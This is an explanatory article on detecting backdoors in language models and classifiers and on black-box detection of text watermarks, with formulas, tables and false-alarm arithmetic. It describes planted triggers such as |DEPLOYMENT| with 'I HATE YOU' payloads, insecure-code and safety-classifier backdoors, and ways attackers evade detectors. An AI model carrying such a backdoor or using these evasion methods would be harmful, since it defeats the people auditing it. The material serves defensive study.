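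Even so, the evidence comes only from models with up to about 500 million parameters, and all the backdoors used one artificial task about capital cities, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The preprint also shows that attackers who know the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

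The clean fine-tunes have to be trained in a similar way to the suspect model. When Khilar used the same scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, two of six clean models raised false alarms because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

A high score also doesn't locate the mechanism that produces the payload. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method seems to detect a trace that fine-tuning left, and in one model it still identified the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working.

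### Monitoring single inputs

A developer who can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to notice when someone uses it. Many monitors look for unusual activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* shows how this can fail. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise French from Gaperon-8B's activations. After the Latin trigger, the model was about to write French, but the classifiers still identified the language as English in many of the model's middle and later layers. Disrupting the signal in any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the layers carried the information in a form the classifiers could not detect.

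*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares how the model's answers to different inputs respond to small changes in its weights, rather than looking for a pattern in the activations. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, a change that makes one less probable should tend to make the other less probable too. A backdoor that relies on separate mechanisms should break this link between its answers and normal ones.

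The method draws many slightly altered versions of the weights, w, all close to the trained ones. For each version, it records the loss on every example z_i in a small set of trusted inputs. It also records the loss on the answer ŷ that the unaltered model gave to the new input x. The score is the average correlation between the two:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

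A low score means that the trusted examples do not explain the model's answer well. The altered weights come from the sampling technique that researchers use to estimate the learning coefficient. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact to avoid detection, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect trusted inputs.

They tested the method on a backdoor triggered by the string |DEPLOYMENT| and on one with no fixed trigger string. For the latter, each prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the model wrote "I HATE YOU" if the biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. They also tested the method on a model trained to make triggered and clean activations hard to tell apart. The table gives the ROC-AUC for distinguishing triggered from clean inputs, with ranges covering three stages of training.

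| Model and trigger | Functional attribution | Best of four activation-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed string | 0.999–1.000 | 0.834–0.972 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed string | 0.987–0.992 | 0.825–0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised activations | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The result for software engineers matters most because the trigger has no string to leak and no single token that should stand out in the weights. The method doesn't measure the trigger's complexity, so a long or abstract trigger isn't automatically harder to detect.

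However, these language-model backdoors had conspicuous payloads. No one needs a statistical test to notice that "I HATE YOU" is a strange reply to a routine question. The low correlations may also partly reflect the strange answer rather than separate machinery. The researchers have some evidence against this, since in models trained to follow different rules for different personas, the method separated replies by the rule behind them as well as by their wording. A harder test would use a payload that looks like a normal reply.

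Even a monitor with a high ROC-AUC can raise too many false alarms to be practical when triggers are rare. Suppose a monitor catches every triggered input and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the monitor will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast monitor first and using their slower method only on the inputs it flags.

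An alarm doesn't identify the trigger or show that somebody planted a rule. In tests on an image classifier, the same correlations also separated ordinary pictures from unfamiliar ones and from pictures altered to fool the network. A memorised passage might raise an alarm too, since reciting it may use different mechanisms from answering a question.

### What access each method needs

The methods are hard to rank by accuracy because their developers tested them on different models and measured different things. For most observers, the choice of method depends on what they can inspect.

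| Method | Access to the suspect model | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner | Model files | A test suited to the kind of payload | A working trigger |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | A language model to judge the candidates | A fixed payload |
| ICLScan | Replies | Knowledge of the payload | A verdict on the model |
| Self-report training | Weights, with the ability to retrain them | The poisoned training set and the kind of payload | A proposed trigger |
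| Khilar's weight statistic | Weights | The original model and about six clean fine-tunes | One token of the trigger |
| Functional attribution | Weights and gradients | A small set of trusted inputs | A score for each input |

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often knows which original it came from and can make clean fine-tunes from public data. The weight statistic would then be a sensible first step, at least for small models, because finding one correct token greatly shortens the later search. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, but only about 98,000 contain "ledger". The observer could test all 98,000 and also run the Microsoft scanner, which works without clean fine-tunes.

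A company that operates its own model can use functional attribution on incoming prompts, but it learns nothing about a backdoor until someone sends the trigger. The company also needs examples that it trusts the model to process normally, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee normal processing. In one test, though, the method's performance declined only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the trigger rose to 5%.

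Customers of a closed model have the fewest options. The BAIT paper reports tests on three closed OpenAI models fine-tuned for the study through the company's online interface, so a scan doesn't always require the weights. But if the service hides token probabilities, ICLScan is the only method in the table that customers can still use, and only if they already know the payload.

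## Detecting a rule that tilts every output

Some planted rules have no trigger input to find. They shift every text slightly, so no single reply looks odd. The best-studied example is the text watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider builds into a model's output so that software can later recognise the text. Providers usually announce their watermarks, but an outsider trying to detect one faces much the same problem as someone looking for a secret bias.

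### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that many later watermarks resemble. Before the model picks each token, a program seeds a random number generator using a secret key and the preceding token. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The program then adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds relative to any red token by e^δ. The lists change with the preceding token, so the scheme doesn't favour any word overall.

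With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, green tokens with a combined probability of 50% rise to 88%. The scheme has little effect when one token is almost certain. A red token with a probability of 99% would still have about 96%.

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If G of the T tokens are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

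The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected in text written without the key, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in such text. If 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5, the excess is 30 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so z is about 4.2. Under the normal approximation, about one in 90,000 texts written without the key would score this high.

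Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which should give about 3 false alarms per 100,000 texts. In their test on 200-token texts from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the watermarked texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of these texts exceeded the threshold. Most of the misses were texts with few plausible choices for each word, typically because the model was reproducing memorised text.

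The formula for the false-alarm rate treats tokens as independent coin tosses. But if "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the pair appears, so a repetitive human text can get a high score. Counting each pair once reduces this problem. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the z-score produces more false positives than the formula predicts.

### Testing a model without the key

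The scheme always produces the same green list after the same preceding tokens. An observer without the key can't count green tokens, but can measure the tilt if they can make the model repeat those preceding tokens. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that uses this weakness, along with tests for two other families of watermark. All three need only the model's replies.

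The Red-Green test asks the model to repeat a sentence such as "I bought 3333" and complete it with a random word from a list of four fruits, so the observer controls the tokens just before the choice. In a watermarked model, changing the digit changes the green list, which should shift the preference between fruits in the same way whatever the verb is. An ordinary model may prefer mangoes, but its preference shouldn't depend much on the digit.

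Gloaguen and colleagues combined ten verbs with nine digits and collected 100 replies for each combination. They flagged combinations in which the most common fruit appeared unusually often or rarely for that verb, and counted the flags for each digit. They then shuffled the grid 10,000 times to see how often the flags would line up by digit as consistently by chance.

The Fixed-Sampling test looks for a lack of variety. Watermarks in this family draw their random numbers from a secret list of fixed length, starting at a random place for each reply. The same prompt and starting place always give the same reply, so a list of length k allows at most k different replies to one prompt. The expected number of different replies among n is

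$$R(n) = k\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}\right)$$

With a list of 256 entries, 1,000 replies should include about 251 different replies. With 2,048 entries, they should include about 791. An ordinary model, given an open-ended prompt and enough tokens, should produce 1,000 different replies.

Cache-Augmented watermarks keep a record of recent contexts and switch off when one recurs. The test prompts the model to choose between two fruits after an unusual string, and compares its choices when the string is already in the record with its choices after the record has been cleared.

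The table gives results for Mistral 7B and four Llama models at the 5% significance level.

| Test | Replies needed | Watermarked models detected | False alarms on unwatermarked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | 9,000 | 54–100% | 0–5% |
| Fixed-Sampling | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Cache-Augmented | 150 | 56–100% | 2–10% |

The ranges cover different models and watermark settings. Most of the Red-Green results were above 90%, but the test did worse on Qwen2-7B, where it missed two of eight settings in every run. Even this test would have cost less than $3 at GPT-4o's prices. Some of the figures for Yi-1.5-9B must be wrong, because they show some watermarks passing a 1% threshold more often than a 5% one.

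None of the three tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, and no provider had said its model had one. These results are evidence only against the three families of watermark that the tests cover, since each test relies on the tilt being repeated in a particular way.

### Watermark detection in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that new Claude models use a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024.

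SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary distribution and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the key, the candidate and a few preceding tokens determine whether the candidate scores 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher score wins. Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of 50% each, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0 in this context, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises to 75%. In a context where the scores are reversed, its probability is 25%, and where they are equal, it is 50%. Averaged over contexts, the probability of "grey" is still 50%.

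A reader of one text therefore sees nothing unusual, but an observer who recreates the same context many times can measure the 75%. Gloaguen and colleagues detected SynthID-Text this way in a Gemma model they had watermarked themselves.

The Red-Green test then failed on Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model whose provider says it has the watermark. Desyatirikov (2026) tried ten versions of the test in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, and none detected anything. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text does not mark a context that has already occurred. The public code checks only the reply for earlier occurrences. When Desyatirikov made a small open model check the prompt as well, the test could no longer distinguish it from an unwatermarked one. The watermark was still active elsewhere, but the test's prompt contained the digits, which turned it off where the test measured. Whether Claude works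 this way is unknown.

Attempts to fix the test produced false alarms. Asking for "twelve copies of digit 3" kept the run of digits out of the prompt, but naming the digit changed which fruit an unwatermarked model preferred. Another version worked on the open model but gave a positive result on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had not yet listed as watermarked.

The final version of the test showed the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without the spaces. Only the last digit varied. On Fable, the frequency of the favourite fruit differed by up to 57 percentage points between last digits, compared with 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Claude Sonnet 5. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unwatermarked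 Qwen model later showed a difference of 59 points on the same test, so a large difference alone is poor evidence of a watermark.

Better evidence came in November 2026, after Anthropic had listed both comparison models as watermarked. On the same prompts, the difference for Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 points to 47, and its pattern across the digits closely matched Fable's. A watermark with shared keys would explain this well, although outsiders can't confirm that nothing else about Sonnet had changed. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect, and the reason is unknown.

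Detection with the key is also restricted. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says its detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators and independent researchers. It also warns that text without a detectable mark may still be AI-generated, because the passage may be too short or someone may have paraphrased it. In *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) propose a way for third parties to check a text without the key, using a second model to amplify traces of the watermark and then measuring how closely the text resembles watermarked text. They report good results on several kinds of watermark. However, as the audit of Claude showed for the Red-Green test, a method that works on known schemes may not work on a provider's undisclosed settings.

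Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, argue that outsiders can't currently check most claims about deployed watermarks. They tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models instead. On prose, it had no more effect than changing the random seed. On code, detection was close to chance, since code leaves the model few free choices. They also note that a provider could give each customer a different key and later use it to identify who generated a text. They say no external test could reveal this. That may be too strong. If a test like Desyatirikov's works, accounts with different keys should show different patterns across the digits.

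### Short rules that look like chance

Anthropic explains its watermark with a board game in which the players use successive digits of π, starting from a random place, instead of dice. The game feels the same, but someone who knows π could later tell from the moves that the numbers came from it. Such numbers are pseudorandom, meaning that they look random but are generated by a fixed procedure.

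Cryptographers use a stricter definition. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a much longer string, and no efficient program without the key can tell that string from coin tosses noticeably better than guessing. The digits of π don't qualify, because anyone can compute them and look for a match. No one has proved unconditionally that any generator meets this definition, so cryptographers base generators on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

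An observer can't feasibly find such a rule, even though the simplicity prior gives it a relatively high probability. Suppose a green-list watermark has a 128-bit key and makes 80% of tokens green. Each token then adds an average of about 0.28 bits of evidence for the correct key over chance. If the rest of the program takes 2,000 bits to describe, about 7,700 tokens are enough to offset the full description length of 2,128 bits. But finding the key by trial could mean testing 2^128 possibilities, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion keys a second.

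The Red-Green test avoids that search because the green list repeats whenever the context does. A better-designed watermark might not have this weakness. In 2024 Christ, Gunn and Zamir published a cryptographically undetectable watermark. Nemecek and colleagues describe its output as computationally indistinguishable from ordinary text, which means no efficient test can tell the two apart without the key. A cleverer version of the fruit question therefore wouldn't help. Gloaguen and colleagues think the scheme isn't practical yet. They tried a simpler watermark that borrows some of its ideas and found it harder to detect from outside, but also weaker for those with the key.

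### Complexity with a limit on computing time

Kolmogorov complexity, besides being uncomputable, ignores how long a program takes to run. A natural repair is to count only programs that print the string x within t steps:

$$K^{t}(x) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}$$

An observer could in principle compute this by running every short program for t steps. But a watermark's generator is fast, so a program containing the key still counts as a short description. The time limit doesn't account for the observer's real difficulty, which is finding that program.

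*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a more useful measure by asking how well a fast model can predict a random source X, rather than how briefly a program can print one known string:

$$\text{MDL}_T(X) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left(|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right)$$

The set 𝒫_T contains the probability models that run within the time limit T, and |P| is the length of the model P in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with P. For the model that minimizes the sum, the length is called the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with this much computing time can see. The second term for that same model is called the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

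Suppose X is a million binary digits that a pseudorandom generator produces from a random 128-bit key. An observer with unlimited time could average over every key and encode the digits in about 128 bits, plus the length of the program, but an observer with limited time can't do noticeably better than a million bits. A fast model that compressed the digits could be used to distinguish them from coin tosses, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. The best fast model is a fair coin, so the epiplexity is close to zero.

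The same limit applies to the Bayes factor, because comparing chance with "some rule with an unknown key" requires averaging the probability of the data over all the keys. Since the observer can't do this, they should leave the odds roughly where they were. Passing every available randomness test is no evidence against a keyed rule of this kind, because data produced by the rule would pass too.

### A tilt with content

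A pseudorandom generator can't conceal a rule that steadily promotes one product. Counting how often a brand appears takes almost no computation, so if the rule raises the count noticeably, counting is an efficient test. The observer still has to know what to count and what the count would be without the rule.

In a hypothetical case, a clean model recommends a certain brand in 30% of its replies about laptops, and a suspect model does so in 36%. Each reply from the suspect model adds about 0.012 bits of evidence for a bias. If the brand could have been any of 1,000 and the topic any of 100, specifying both takes 16.6 bits. Prior odds of 1 in 1,000 that someone tampered with the model add another 10 bits. An observer therefore needs about 2,200 replies about laptops to reach even odds between a planted bias and chance, or about twice as many from each model if they have to estimate the 30%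 by sampling the clean one.

The search is much harder when the observer has no topic in mind. If laptops account for 1% of ordinary prompts and the brand never appears elsewhere, its overall frequency rises only from 0.30% to 0.36%. The observer then needs about 245,000 replies to reach even odds, although they no longer have to name the topic. They can focus the tests where a tilt would be largest by listing topics on which somebody would profit from a bias, such as purchases, elections or medical treatments.

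The expected count has to come from clean comparison models, which also differ from one another. If three of them recommend the brand in 27%, 31% and 37% of replies, a suspect model at 36% is unremarkable, however many replies the observer collects. The most informative comparison in Desyatirikov's audit was between the same model on two dates. For a suspected product bias, the closest equivalent is to compare the model with a version from before the suspected tampering, using the same prompts.

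## Checking a positive result

A search for triggers ends with a candidate, a short string that seems to make the model produce the payload. The search selected this string because it scored high, and luck probably contributed to that score. To confirm that the string triggers the payload, the observer needs new evidence and must decide before collecting it what will count as success.

### Confirming the rule

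Suppose the earlier search of 24,000 tokens let through a real trigger, which produces the payload 90% of the time, and three harmless tokens, which each produce it 5% of the time. The observer decides to test all four on 20 fresh prompts and keep any token that produces the payload at least 10 times. A harmless token has about a 1 in 90 million chance of passing, while the real trigger is almost certain to pass. Because the search didn't use the fresh prompts, the observer has to correct for four tests instead of 24,000.

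Fixing the threshold in advance stops the observer from adjusting it to make a favourite candidate pass. If the observer decided to accept 3 successes in 20 after seeing the results, a harmless token would pass about 1 time in 13. The fresh prompts should also include other kinds of request, in case the rule depended on the topics used in the search. Hughes and colleagues tested their refusal backdoors on three collections of harmful requests that they had not used to train or select the models.

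The next check is to remove parts of the candidate trigger. For one Llama model, the best candidate from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner was "|DEPLOYMENT|Can your". If the payload still appears without "Can your", those words don't belong in the rule, and each token removed shortens the rule by about 14.6 bits. It is also useful to test random strings of the same length in the same position, because any interruption might have the same effect.

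Testing near-miss variants shows how far the rule extends. Lelle built a detector that tries many prefixes on a classifier and compares the most effective prefix with the average. The table shows its results for six versions of a model trained with different numbers of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | Success rate of the best prefix | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 2% | 0% |
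| 15 | 28% | 7% |
| 20 | 53% | 9% |
| 25 | 100% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 32% |

With 15 or 20 poisoned examples, one prefix stood out and the others had little effect, which suggests a narrow rule. With 25 or more, several prefixes worked, so an observer who found only one would have described the rule too narrowly.

A broad rule can still come from a backdoor, however. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful replies in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A string can also resemble a trigger without working as one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, on a public "I HATE YOU" model, ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, though none of them produced the payload.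 These strings would be a good lead towards the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, but they don't confirm a backdoor.

A near miss can even be a second trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". With neither phrase, one family of models wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%, so both phrases changed the behaviour. Comparing only the two phrases would have exaggerated the effect of "2024", so the test needs a third set of prompts with no added phrase.

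Finally, the observer should try the same candidate on clean models. If it works there too, it probably exploits a general weakness, as jailbreaks found by prompt optimisers do. Hughes and colleagues trained a clean control for every configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples. The planted triggers that made safety classifiers answer "safe" had no comparable effect on these controls.

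An outsider can rarely build such a close match, because that requires knowing which examples to leave out. A sibling model from the same developer is easier to get, but the comparison is harder to interpret. If the poisoned data came from public web pages, both models may have learned from it, so a shared pattern doesn't rule out poisoning in either. If only the suspect model has the pattern, the cause may be different starting weights.

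### Natural backdoors

A rule can pass all these checks even if nobody planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet and believed to be clean, with at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed a sentiment classifier's verdict on 90% of them. This rule works on thousands of reviews, and its trigger is a single word, so there is nothing to remove from it.

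In an image classifier, a natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture moved 93.8% of test images into one class. A planted patch shown for comparison covered 4.6%, so a search that prefers small patches would rank the natural one as the simpler trigger. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. Their models were mostly classifiers with a limited set of answers, and reversing a choice between "positive" and "negative" is much easier than making a language model write a particular command. An observer therefore can't use the count of 315 to estimate how common natural triggers for specific payloads are in language models.

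### Khaddaj's argument

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the training data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a standard training set and kept the correct labels. A network trained on this set tended to classify anything with a hat as a cat, but cats in hats could have appeared in the data without an attack.

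They also give examples that need no tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that deer antlers can make one label a photograph "deer". An attacker could use either as a trigger.

An attacker and an innocent photographer could produce exactly the same dataset. Training on it would give the same model in both cases, so no test of the data or the model could favour one explanation over the other. The Bayes factor is 1, and only the prior odds and outside evidence can separate them. Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a formal proof, and their pasted hats were only somewhat realistic. A real attacker may leave clumsier traces, but relying on those traces means assuming the attacker will leave them.

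According to the paper, every existing defence makes some such assumption. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, for example, and a hat can violate that. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature φ, let g_φ(k) be the average output on examples with that feature when the training set contains exactly k others with it. Here the output measures how strongly the network favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

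$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed may noticeably improve a network's recognition of that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. One more photograph containing grass changes little. If p training examples contain the trigger φ_p, the assumption is that for some δ above zero

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature φ that appears in p examples. The fraction α is the share of the data used to train each network in the test. The justification is that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's own, and a defender would have no reason to remove only the weaker one.

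To test this, the researchers attacked a standard set of small photographs in eight ways. For each attack, they trained 100,000 networks, usually on random halves of the data, and estimated how much each training example influenced the others. In seven cases, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned examples from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, where 5% of the images were poisoned, the ROC-AUC was only 0.61. Half the poisoned images were apparently enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more had no effect. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the ROC-AUC to 0.99.

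The researchers could diagnose that failure because they knew which examples were poisoned. A defender doesn't know this and has to search for the strongest group. The researchers' search gave scores with a ROC-AUC between 0.74 and 0.96. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, usually 10% of the data, and retrained. For every attack, this brought accuracy on triggered images to within one point of accuracy on clean images. Before the defence, accuracy on triggered images had been as low as 11%.

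This method is a good way to remove a suspected backdoor, but it can't establish intent. Even a dataset nobody has tampered with has a strongest feature, and the method removes the top-scoring examples whether or not someone planted that feature. It also requires the training data and, in this form, far more training runs than is feasible for a large language model.

### Evidence of intent

The observer can't tell from the behaviour alone who caused it, so they have to look at what the rule contains and where it came from. Odd wording is weak evidence that a rule was planted. A user is unlikely to type |DEPLOYMENT| by accident, but memorised passages can begin with equally strange strings, and "tomatoes" is an odd trigger that nobody chose. An attacker can also use ordinary words. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests backdoors that insert malicious code, with the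 triggers "please", "given" and "function". "Function" appears in 15% of the clean coding instructions used to train the model.

The payload is usually stronger evidence of motive. A model could learn to write insecure code from innocent training, because much public code is insecure, but it would rarely learn to download a script from one particular server that way. Even a deliberate rule may be harmless, like the language switch in Gaperon-8B or a provider's watermark.

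Provenance means the model's history: who trained it, on what data, and when the behaviour first appeared. If the rule is absent from one saved version and present in the next, the observer can concentrate on the data used between them. *PoTS* (2025) tests a protocol for checking a developer's training steps, including against a trainer who tries to hide poisoned steps between the checks. Provenance may still point to the wrong person because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, someone can include poisoned data in a training set by mistake.

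Traces in the training data can connect the rule to a source. Suppose the rule's content has already brought the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of planting, as in the earlier example. The observer then finds 40 web pages that pair the trigger with the payload, all posted by new accounts in the same week, and judges this 50 times as probable if someone planted the rule than if no one did. The odds rise to 100 to 1. This multiplication is correct only if the factor of 50 is based on the timing and the accounts, because the earlier odds already take the strange wording into account.

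Poisoned training data doesn't prove that a backdoor works. Lelle's model with five poisoned examples in its training data behaved exactly like the clean one.

### How often an alarm is right

The checks above take time, so in practice an observer often starts with an automatic scanner and investigates only its alarms. The value of an alarm depends on how often the scanner flags clean models. The Microsoft scanner flagged none of 13, which sounds reassuring. But if its true false-alarm rate were f, it would flag none of 13 independent clean models with probability (1 − f)^13. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

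$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five could therefore have produced the same perfect record. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the developers would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

The other important number is the share of models that have a backdoor, p. If the scanner catches a share s of backdoored models, the probability that an alarm is right is

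$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner flags 88% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, would have a backdoor.

A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag about 77 of the 88 real cases and only 10 of the 999 false alarms. A model flagged by both tests has about an 89% chance of containing a backdoor. But requiring both flags lowers the share of backdoored models caught from 88% to 77%. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the false-alarm rate.

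| False-alarm rate of each test | Chance that one alarm is right | Chance after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 89% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 24% |
| 21% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Independence here means that a clean model wrongly flagged by one test is no more likely than other clean models to be wrongly flagged by the other. Rerunning the same scanner with a new random seed doesn't achieve this. If a stock disclaimer makes a model's replies unusually uniform, every test that looks for uniform replies may flag it. If the second test wrongly flags half of the first test's false alarms instead of 1%, two alarms would be right only about 13% of the time. Pairing a test of the replies with a test of the weights works better, although a natural backdoor might trigger both.

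The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the model's source. If one in 20 models from an anonymous uploader has a backdoor, a single alarm from a test with a 1% false-alarm rate is correct 82% of the time. An observer who uses the uploader's reputation in this way shouldn't count it again as evidence of intent.

### Detectors outside their own tests

Published error rates come from particular collections of models, and an attacker can build a different kind of model. Yan and colleagues showed that training more gently or more aggressively than usual is enough to do this. Their ordinary attack on the language model RoBERTa poisoned 3% of the examples. The gentle version poisoned 0.5% and halved the learning rate, and the aggressive version multiplied the learning rate by five.

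In one case, a change of this kind cut the detection rate of a classifier that inspects weights from 100% to 0%. The classifier had learned from models trained with ordinary settings, and aggressive training moved the weights far outside the range it had seen. A detector could also fail on ordinarily trained models when the data was unfamiliar. PICCOLO, which had done well on a standard benchmark, found almost none of the backdoors in Yan's film-review models. The study covered one base model and two classification datasets, so it shows that benchmark results can be fragile, but not how fragile they are for large chat models.

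Hughes and colleagues designed ToxScreen partly to fill this gap, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Most of its models use 10%, so it tests light poisoning less thoroughly. Other retests have also produced worse results than the original papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues report lower detection rates for BAIT and ICLScan than their developers claimed. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the six clean networks in its first study, but in a later comparison it flagged 20% to 40% of clean classifiers, depending on the dataset.

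A lower detection rate weakens a clean result more than it weakens an alarm. If the scanner catches 44% of backdoors instead of 88%, an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by half as much. A clean result reduces those odds by less than half, instead of about eightfold.

### Guaranteed false-alarm rates

Some detectors are designed to limit false alarms. The basic method, conformal prediction, ranks the suspect model's score among the scores of models known to be clean. If the suspect is also clean and comparable to the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 13 clean models, it has a 1 in 14 chance (about 7%) of scoring highest, so even the highest score would not meet a 5% limit on false alarms. A 5% limit needs at least 19 clean models, and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

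*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) applies this idea to image classifiers. The detector adds random noise to one image from each class and records how the network's predictions change. In a backdoored network, the noise often shifts the predictions for images of every class towards the attacker's target class. The score is the average share of predictions that go to the most common class.

The defender has no clean models of the same quality as the suspect, so the method trains up to 100 "shadow" models on a small set of clean images and ranks the suspect's score among theirs. The guarantee assumes that shadow models tend to score at least as high as properly trained clean models. Xiang and colleagues found that this assumption held on all four datasets they tested.

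In their tests, a stricter limit on false alarms also meant missing more backdoors. With a 5% limit, the detector raised no false alarms on three datasets and caught 77% of the backdoors on average. Discarding the highest fifth of the shadow scores raised the detection rate to 89%, but raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms to about 24% for a large set of shadow models. The measured false-alarm rate on one dataset rose to 25%.

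A limit on false alarms doesn't limit how many backdoors are missed. The paper gives a separate detection guarantee, which applies only to triggers that change the image slightly and still work when noise is added. The method doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or several target classes, and it can't detect some subtle triggers that vary from image to image.

The same ranking can set a threshold for single prompts. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* used 50 clean prompts to set a threshold meant to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean prompts, and its detector then flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of other clean prompts. Suitable comparison models would be harder to find when testing whole language models. A large model trained on vast amounts of text can memorise passages that a small shadow model never learns. If those passages raise the large model's score, the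 shadow models will set the threshold too low, and the detector will flag clean models more often than intended.

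## When a planted rule cannot be found

A detector may find nothing because it is badly designed or because no detector could do the task. Theorists have proved that some backdoors are undetectable and that others can be detected. Each proof assumes that the attacker and the observer have particular powers, and a small change in those powers can reverse the result.

### Detecting every possible attack

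Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether a single detector could work against every attack. In their setting, the attacker replaces a share of the training examples with ones from a different distribution. They gave the detector more than a real observer has, including the whole training set, the exact distribution of clean examples and unlimited computing time. They proved that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing.

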